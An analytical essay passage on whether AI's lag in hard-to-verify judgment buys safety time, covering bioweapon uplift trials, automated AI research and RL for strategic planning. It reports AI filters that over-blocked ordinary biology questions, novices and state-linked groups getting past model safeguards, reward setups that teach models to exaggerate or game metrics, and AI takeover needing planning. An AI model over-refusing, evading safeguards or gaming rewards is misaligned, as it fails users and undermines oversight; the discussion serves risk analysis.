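The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with newer models, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future trials might find. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis came out, and some might now give higher estimates.

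Developers have to judge how dangerous their models are without this evidence. Like OpenAI's rules on cyber, their safety rules for biology set thresholds for stronger safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic's own novice trials were part of why it placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in those trials as notable, and point out that earlier studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

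Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models in the Active Site trial, which found no significant uplift. That result is compatible with Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic acted on a danger it couldn't exclude, while Active Site measured what an average beginner achieved in eight weeks. A company that waits for a significant result from a trial with a 36% chance of finding one will usually act too late. But a model can also meet the "can't rule out" standard without helping anybody in a laboratory.

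Anthropic has made stronger claims about later models, saying in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was better than experts at some very difficult biology tasks and could give practical support with others. This is a company's account of its own product, and it leaves open how much a beginner could do with that support. Anthropic had launched the model with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. An August update cut those false alarms by about 85%, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists wider access.

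Unless they remove biology from the training data, developers depend heavily on such filters and on checks of who is asking. These safeguards worked badly in the study of computer-based tasks, where about 90% of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past those of mid-2025 models. Newer filters may be better. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in September that research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls. Trained scientists in such efforts need much less help than a novice.

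### How much tacit knowledge protects

People who doubt that AI can help a novice make a weapon usually point to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice. Researchers distinguish three kinds, and AI has very different prospects with each.

Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, such as which of two suppliers' products fails more often in warm weather. Models can learn it from published fragments, and their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that they have learned a lot of it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand or an eye for unhealthy cells. Written answers convey it poorly, and participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group that has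 learned to work together. For example, one person might notice a fault and another might remember what caused it last time.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes the fullest argument that hard-to-verify skills are a strong barrier to biological weapons. She draws on the history of state weapons programmes and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to argue that money, materials and published science weren't enough. Success also depended on experienced teams, and on managers who kept those teams together and let them share what they knew. Aum had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. On this account, a chatbot could give a loner better instructions, but a lack of instructions was rarely the main obstacle.

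SecureBio's reply is Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the term lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. Their estimates are:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping things sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
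| Recognising common failures that have known remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They accept that a novice's lack of expert judgment is a real barrier, but think a dangerous outcome may not require that judgment. As evidence that basic skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who compete to engineer biological systems.

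Those students had teachers, and many had years to learn, so the Active Site trial is better evidence. It supports Jia and colleagues on manual skill. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks with no teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. The trial gives less support to the claim that basic skills are enough, because success rates on the other two core tasks were below 20%, and the participants never had to combine the tasks, set up a laboratory or obtain the materials.

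The two sides are also partly talking about different projects. Ouagrham-Gormley studied organisations that mostly wanted dependable weapons in quantity, while Jia and colleagues have in mind one person who would settle for much less. The main question is whether that person needs expert judgment, and outsiders can't easily check. Nobody can responsibly run the experiment, and publishing a detailed argument that the simple route works would help people who want to build such a weapon.

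The person doing the lab work has to learn somatic skill themselves, and learning to handle cells takes weeks or months however quickly AI's judgment improves. This delays each attacker once, and an attacker can practice before the AI model they need exists. Only the last two rows of the table, adapting procedures and diagnosing new failures, describe judgment that an AI might supply and that might come late enough to buy time for safety.

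### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested that judgment with 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions that Zhang and colleagues used.) An AI agent gets everything the scientists had on file when they made the decision and has to commit to the next step. The paper scores the agent's answer against a rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

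The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They improved when given a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the knowledge but didn't see that it was relevant. This is close to what people mean by a lack of research taste. It is also a reason for caution about premise 3, because a human partner with some experience could supply the hint.

We should be careful with the 41% score because the test's makers work for Gamow Labs, a company seeking partners for this work, and each agent attempted each task only once. The rubric also counts the laboratory's decision as the right answer, although another experiment might have been as good, so the agents' judgment may be somewhat better than the score suggests.

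LabBench also shows how developers might get around slow feedback by using a laboratory's archive of finished experiments. Turning an old decision into a scored task takes work, but checking an answer then takes minutes, as with the answer keys that Wei calls front-loading. In November 2026 OpenAI did something similar for reading raw data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks meant to capture the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that polished journal figures leave out. If developers train on tasks like these, the lag in laboratory judgment could shrink without new experiments. However, an archive has no results for experiments that nobody tried, so a model trained on it may learn to imitate the laboratory's habits along with its good decisions.

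### Robots and faster feedback

Robots offer another way to get more feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project to make a standard test protein more cheaply without using living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost from the best published figure of $698 a gram to $422.

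This problem suited the method unusually well because the score was a single number, thousands of mixtures could run side by side, and little was lost when one failed. Even so, the six rounds took six months. In the coding experiment described earlier, a training step allowed 128 attempts of at most 15 minutes each, and at that pace 36,000 attempts would take about three days. The robots could make many attempts in each round, but there were few rounds to learn from, so each choice of what to try mattered more.

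People also did much of the work that calls for judgment. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the scientists chose the problem, the goal and the limits on the experiments GPT-5 could design. The largest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access and data tools, but the scientists improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

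Ordinary laboratories have seen much less benefit. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% saw it in the wet lab. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that also found AI helps researchers less in the lab than elsewhere. Surveys like these measure use, which could rise quickly once the equipment is easy to rent. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service in which customers describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for having robots run it.

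A service like that could remove the somatic barrier for its customers, since the robots do the pipetting. But the company running it can refuse suspicious orders, and a check like that is harder to arrange for a private laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse suspicious orders. AI companies and scientists have urged the US government to require these DNA companies to screen every order for dangerous sequences and check who is buying, but by November 2026 Congress had not passed such a law.

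Screening would help whether or not AI's judgment improves, and it can be developed without waiting for cells to grow. Vaccines and treatments require cell experiments and then trials in people. Slow feedback therefore delays medical defences at least as much as it delays an attacker, so the extra time is most useful for work on screening.

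## AI engineering and research taste

Biology is slow partly because cells take days to grow. AI research can move much faster because many of its experiments run on a computer in minutes, and its speed affects when other AI capabilities arrive. A company that trains better models sooner gets models that are better at hacking and planning sooner, and eventually perhaps models whose judgment no longer lags. The earlier model of safety time used fixed values for *a* and *b*, the speeds at which AI does checkable work and judgment work, but AI research raises both. If AI research went twice as fast, the 17-month wait calculated earlier for a twentyfold longer time horizon would shrink to eight or nine months.

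The lag in hard-to-verify skills could prevent this if AI research depends heavily on research taste, the judgment of which questions, experiments and interpretations are worth pursuing.

### Which parts of AI research are checkable

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code and oversee the training, while researchers decide what experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Engineering is usually easier to check, but not always. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorts the work by how easily someone can check it. The table sorts it the same way and adds examples of checks.

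| Work | How someone could check it | Cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification | Compare its results at small scale with those of a slow version known to be right | Yes |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Run tests | Yes |
| Trying new prompts or scaffolds | Run a benchmark | Yes, if a good benchmark exists |
| Building training environments | Train a model in them and see what it learned | Unclear |
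| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Run a large part of the training | No |
| Choosing an idea, designing the experiment and interpreting it | Wait for bigger experiments to confirm it | No |

According to Greenblatt, little of what AI companies now do fits neatly into the first three rows. So, outside his trillion-fold hypothetical, he expects only a moderate speed-up from AIs that excel at just the work in those rows.

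Progress on the first row has been very fast. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean real training runs would go 52 times faster. Comparisons between models are fairer because they all start from the same code.

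Easily checked results aren't enough for AI to do well when the work also needs new ideas. Greenblatt gave an AI a task with easily checked results, asking it to improve something that people had already optimised well. He estimates that it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding ideas, choosing which to investigate and dividing its time between them, and it spent most of its effort on small adjustments. By contrast, the AI did months of useful work on the two huge programming projects he tried.

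### What the companies measure

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5.

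Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement. The scale is also a poor measure of research taste. A person still writes the high-level prompt at AL4, so the share of work that Claude leads could reach 100% without Claude ever choosing a research question.

OpenAI judges progress by the tasks its agents finish. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in September the company announced it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

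OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month roughly gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, only slightly slower than METR's four. Naam found a slower trend at OpenAI, but for a shorter period and at 80% success.

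We shouldn't put much weight on a curve through two points. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If they now delegate easier tasks, the agents have improved less than the rates suggest. They may equally be delegating harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the figures are some evidence against premise 1, because they come from real research work and not from tasks that METR chose because they could be scored automatically.

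Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when the task was monitoring a training run, 35% when it was launching one, and 25% when it required code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

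Checkability alone doesn't determine success, since writing code is one of the easiest tasks on this list to check but is at the bottom. One reason may be that the code for running a large model has to work across many machines under heavy load, which a test on one machine can't confirm. The coding tasks may also be harder. The low success rate for building training environments matters more for the future. Companies use these environments to teach models new skills, so an AI that could build good ones would help make other tasks checkable. An agent that builds a bad one may not notice, because a flawed environment still produces scores.

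### Twice as fast, but for how long?

Measures of activity don't show whether models are improving faster. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to finding one, with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks. The underlying estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

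METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also points out that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is.

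In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported far larger gains, putting their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If staff really did part of the work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed, then by Amdahl's law the slow part would have to be about 48% of the original work for the whole to go 1.9 times faster. Some of the slow part would be judgment, but some would be waiting for experiments to run, so the gap between 12 and 1.9 doesn't measure how much taste holds Anthropic back.

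In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable concern, but public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

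A company can double its pace without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose one improvement in AI takes 12 months, and the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more work because researchers have already used the easy ideas. If the better AI makes research 30% faster, the next improvement takes about 11 months, the one after that about 10, and progress keeps speeding up. If the better AI makes research only 10% faster, the next improvement takes about 13 months, and progress slows unless the company adds chips or staff.

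A September 2026 study led by METR (Cunningham and colleagues) found that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's November findings are compatible with that, because a company can go twice as fast without its feedback loops sustaining themselves. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

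Anthropic's index covers easily verified tasks, so AI may have sped up progress only on those. If so, dangers that depend on easily verified skills, such as hacking, would arrive sooner, but strategic planning might not. Whether progress on judgment also speeds up depends partly on whether companies find ways to train it, and research taste is the kind of judgment they have most reason to train.

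### Testing research taste

Anthropic tested models' research taste using records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and five months later Mythos Preview won 64%.

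Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had chosen badly, so winning 64% of them doesn't show that a model is better than a researcher. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also wins 20% of those, researchers would have to choose badly about 68% of the time for it to win half of all decisions. Skilled researchers presumably choose badly much less often. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress.

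*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a stronger test because it compares models with experts on the same problems. Its eight open-ended tasks resemble frontier AI research. The model being tested designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Every model gets the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the scores. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours after it starts.

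Sherburn measures experimental taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Someone who matches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste, or a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The comparison was demanding because the baseline was the best expert attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts with at least two per task. But the estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

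The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final scores, however, performance has kept doubling every 14.6 months.

These two trends could describe the same progress if experts' scores rise quickly early in a task and slowly later. Experts would then need little extra computing to go from a poor score to a mediocre one, so an early model that made that improvement would raise its multiplier only a little. They would need far more to go from a good score to a slightly better one, so a later model that made that improvement would raise its multiplier a lot. The recent three-month doubling may therefore reflect the slowdown in experts' scores more than a sudden improvement in models' taste.

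Even so, TasteVal is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is far from having good research taste. Greenblatt wrote in his spring 2026 post that using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts requires taste at least as good as theirs, which he thought was at least several years away at the current rate. By October, Opus 5.5 had beaten Sherburn's experts on much the same measure. However, those experts may not have been the best in the field, and TasteVal's computing budget would last a single H100 less than two days, whereas companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips. Greenblatt may still be right about research on that scale.

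An open-ended project also requires more than good experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected the results. Two cases can't establish how often that happens, and scientists may be hard on answers that differ from their own.

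### Can companies train taste, or do without it?

Many AI researchers think people will keep their advantage over AI in research taste for some time. OpenAI asked its staff who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. Staff who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae, and another said their idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher was not at all confident that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

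The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can train research taste in AI, because good research ideas eventually improve benchmark scores. A company can train one model with a new idea and one without it, and see which does better. This feedback is fairly accurate, but slow and expensive to get. Taste in short stories is harder to train this way because editors may never agree on which stories are good.

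A training step with 128 attempts, like the coding step described earlier, would use about 5,100 chip-hours if each attempt used the full 40 chip-hours that TasteVal allows. A large AI company could easily supply that much computing power. Time is a bigger obstacle, because 100 steps of 40 hours each would take over five months. Running each experiment on eight chips instead of one might cut this to about three weeks, if the work divides neatly.

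Companies can't train research taste directly on large experiments, as Greenblatt also points out, because it would take too much compute. If a single experiment uses 10,000 chips for a week, a training step with 128 such attempts would use 215 million chip-hours, or a million chips for nine days. Companies would instead have to train taste on small experiments and hope that it carries over to large ones. Greenblatt thinks this might not be very hard, but ideas that work at small scale can fail at large scale. In one Anthropic project on AI safety, agents far outdid two human researchers, but the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

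Getting feedback from old research records takes fewer resources. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the judge had access to how each session ended, and a company could use the same judge to reward a model in training. Anthropic would have plenty of records, since about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. As with laboratory archives, though, nobody knows what would have happened if the researcher had taken the model's suggestion. The judge's verdict is therefore a guess, and a model could learn to propose steps that merely look sensible in hindsight.

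Companies might also replace taste with large numbers of cheap experiments. As an invented example, suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an AI's. The researcher then needs five experiments on average to find an idea that works, and the AI needs 50. If each experiment takes one chip for an hour at $2, the AI's poor taste costs an extra $90. If each takes 10,000 chips for a week at the same rate, the researcher spends about $17 million and the AI about $168 million. Premise 3, that checkable work can't replace judgment, is therefore weak for small experiments and much stronger for large ones.

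How much research taste matters depends on how much progress comes from small, unremarkable research. Anthropic argues that big ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Greenblatt also believes that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed up progress considerably. Both may be right, but Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Someone still has to choose which ideas get the scarce chips, and bad choices waste them.

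The hardest skill to train may be choosing which problem to work on. TasteVal gives each model a fixed problem, and Anthropic's researchers had chosen their problems before the sessions began. A company that spends a year on a new way of training models gets one result and never finds out what the rejected alternatives would have produced.

But AI companies already employ people who are good at choosing problems, so their AIs can speed up research without that skill. One researcher can direct many agents, and Anthropic expects research to keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good taste. The limit then becomes human attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic report in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company can reduce that waiting by hiring more people or by letting its agents work longer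 without asking, though people see less of what the agents are doing under the second option.

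## Long-horizon strategic planning

Strategic planning means choosing a course of action that runs for months and revising it as other people respond. It has the same difficulty as choosing a research problem, since nobody finds out what the rejected options would have produced, but the planner also faces opponents. When the pump maker decides whether to buy its rival, for example, the rival may hold out for more money, find another buyer or cut its prices. An AI that tried to take power would also have to plan around other people's responses, unless it found a route that needs little planning.

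Strategy produces feedback. Accountants can count a company's profit, one side usually wins a war, and a forecast turns out right or wrong. But the feedback comes late, there is little of it, and it depends on luck as well as skill.

### What delay costs

Suppose a developer trains a model by RL on 10,000 outcomes and gets one outcome per attempt. This takes 10,000 hours of agent time if each attempt lasts one hour, and 1.6 million hours if each lasts 160 hours, a month of full-time work for a person. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait, but a training step can't begin until the attempts in the previous step have finished. With 128 attempts per step, as in the coding example, 10,000 outcomes take about 78 steps.

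| One attempt lasts | Agent time for 10,000 outcomes | Wait, with 128 attempts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 3 days |
| 160 hours | 1.6 million hours | 17 months |
| 6 months | 44 million hours | 39 years |

Faster agents would shorten the wait in the middle row. An agent that did a person's month of work in 16 hours would cut it to under two months. The last row would not change if its six months are the time that customers and competitors take to react.

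Luck makes each outcome less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan earns 5% more profit than another on average, while luck typically moves profit by 20% either way. By the usual statistical standards, a company would have to try each plan about 250 times to be fairly sure of spotting the better one. Training can average out luck over many different decisions, so it doesn't have to settle every comparison, but a model still learns much less from a year's profit than from whether a piece of code passes a test.

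### How much one score can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that long tasks are also a poor source of information for their cost. He makes the case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), where he counts information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well have gone either way. During pretraining, a model predicts each token and then sees the right one, which gives it at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets one answer for the whole attempt. If attempts pass with probability *p*, that answer carries at most

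$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.47 when a tenth of them do and 0.08 when one in a hundred does. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. For tasks of that length, RL offers roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining does for the same amount of computing, and the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model trained on projects lasting a month each would get a single bit from every one, which makes for very slow learning.

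Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may learn less than the limit in pretraining too. He adds that a developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit of information, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mainly argues that nearly all the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task, while the single bit from RL is entirely about it. The essay's evidence is that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token, but works less well. This explains why RL does so well on code, but it's less encouraging for strategy. According to the essay, RL works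 only when the model already succeeds some of the time and needs a small push in the right direction, so a model that never produces a winning plan gets no push.

Ord also argues from benchmark results. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute while it works on a problem. He expects further increases in RL to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on a few points read from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers, and that a better RL method can greatly improve the returns. In one comparison, a newer method's scaling curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks also counts against Ord's forecast, although outsiders can't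 tell how much of it came from RL.

Ord guesses that RL teaches a narrow skill in great depth, whereas pretraining taught thousands of skills without targeting them. His example is DeepMind's Go program, which could beat any human player but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If he is right, RL on code will make models much better at code but only a little better at strategy, so companies will have to train strategy directly.

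### A simulated year of business

Developers can simulate the world instead of waiting for real results. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, while deliveries fail and customers demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The only score is the model's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

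Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Opus 5 made about 18% of that.

These are general-purpose models, so their rising scores may mean that skill carries over from shorter tasks, which would count against Ord's guess about breadth. But training on simulated shops would also raise the scores without any transfer, and the companies disclose too little about their training to rule this out.

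Each run simulates a year and uses 60 to 100 million tokens to produce a single number, the kind of exchange Ord worried about. In AISI's cyber tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, 10,000 simulated years would cost about $850,000, before the cost of adjusting the model, and a large AI company could pay that many times over. A company can therefore pay to get around Ord's problem wherever a simulation is good enough, so the scarce input for strategy is the time real people take to respond.

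Partial credit would make each run more informative, if the developer can find steps worth rewarding. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, an extra reward for checking its own work, which is useful on almost any coding project, raised the model's success rate by 3.4 points. Suppose a developer rewarded the shopkeeper for its bank balance each month. This would give twelve scores a year instead of one, but the model would learn to let its stock run down, because buying stock lowers this month's balance and pays off only later. The developer could fix that by counting the value of the stock, but would have to foresee every fault of this kind. Rewards for strategy are prone to such faults because a year of losses doesn't show whether a plan is good or bad.

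Games offer another source of outcomes. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, and a win or loss is most informative when the odds are even. Playing against itself helped DeepMind's Go program get so good. But the rules of Go cover every move a player can make, while the pump maker's rival can hire a lawyer, lobby a minister or leak a story to the press.

### Training on forecasts

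Strategists have to predict what a move will lead to, and predictions are easy to check once the outcome is known. Developers can test a model's predictions without waiting by asking about events that happened after its training data ended and hiding every page published after the question's date. Researchers usually score the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

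*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gave models 100,000 true-or-false questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, along with news articles from before the forecast date. An ensemble of seven training runs scored 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger frontier models. It also made a 10% return on simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, though the total profit was only $52.

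In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on events whose outcomes were known. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a model with seven times as many parameters, including on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an experiment that, unlike the previous two, taught the model to look for evidence. It used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and an agent that could search the web, read pages and look up financial data. After a single pass through the questions, the agent's calibration (how closely its stated probabilities matched how often events happened) had improved by 30–40%, and its searches per question had fallen from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the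 cost.

That lead is far too small to show which model is better. If the two models' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.1, the average difference over 265 questions has a standard error of about 0.006, three times the size of the lead. But matching a frontier model from late 2025 with so little computing power is still impressive. All three experiments used much less than a large company has, so they probably understate how far this method can go.

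Training on outcomes can also teach models bad habits. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained this way for long enough may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, a likely sign that they have stopped reasoning properly. *AlphaBet* (2026) points out that a scoring rule that rewards honesty may stop doing so once the training program has processed the scores.

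Even a nearly perfect verifier, such as the outcome of an election, doesn't guarantee good training. The GRPO recipe, for example, can teach a model to exaggerate its forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the model makes two attempts, one saying 70% and the other 90%. Over many such events, the honest forecast has the better average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better). But GRPO also rescales the differences within each group of attempts. With two attempts, this turns every comparison into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The 90% forecast is the better one whenever the event happens, so its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training pushes the model to exaggerate. Leaving out the rescaling removes this fault.

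Forecasting is also only part of strategy. *AlphaBet* notes that earlier methods mostly trained separate forecasts, each made on a single date, and instead trains an agent on decisions at several dates before the same event. That is closer to revising a plan as news arrives, but the forecaster still doesn't change the event. The pump maker needs to know what its profit would be if it bought the rival and what it would be if it didn't, but it can observe only one of these outcomes. A model can learn from thousands of past takeovers how they usually turn out, but companies that buy rivals differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Opponents may also change their behaviour once they know that the other side uses such a model, which makes the problem worse.

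### Does a strategy split into parts?

People who expect AI to get good at long plans often point to its success on huge software projects, such as those Greenblatt estimated would take humans months. One reply to his post offers a different explanation. If a project comes with tests and an existing program to copy, a large crowd of programmers could eventually finish it even if each worked for only a few days, because each could pick a failing test, see what the program should do, fix the code and check that nothing else broke. On this view, AI's success on a year-long project is evidence that it can do a few days of work many times over, but much weaker evidence that it can keep track of a long plan. The same goes for finding security holes, since different people can search different places.

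Greenblatt broadly accepted the point and thought a time horizon defined this way could be just a few days. He added that AIs are extremely good at picking up a complicated project from written notes, so they lose less than people would when work is split up.

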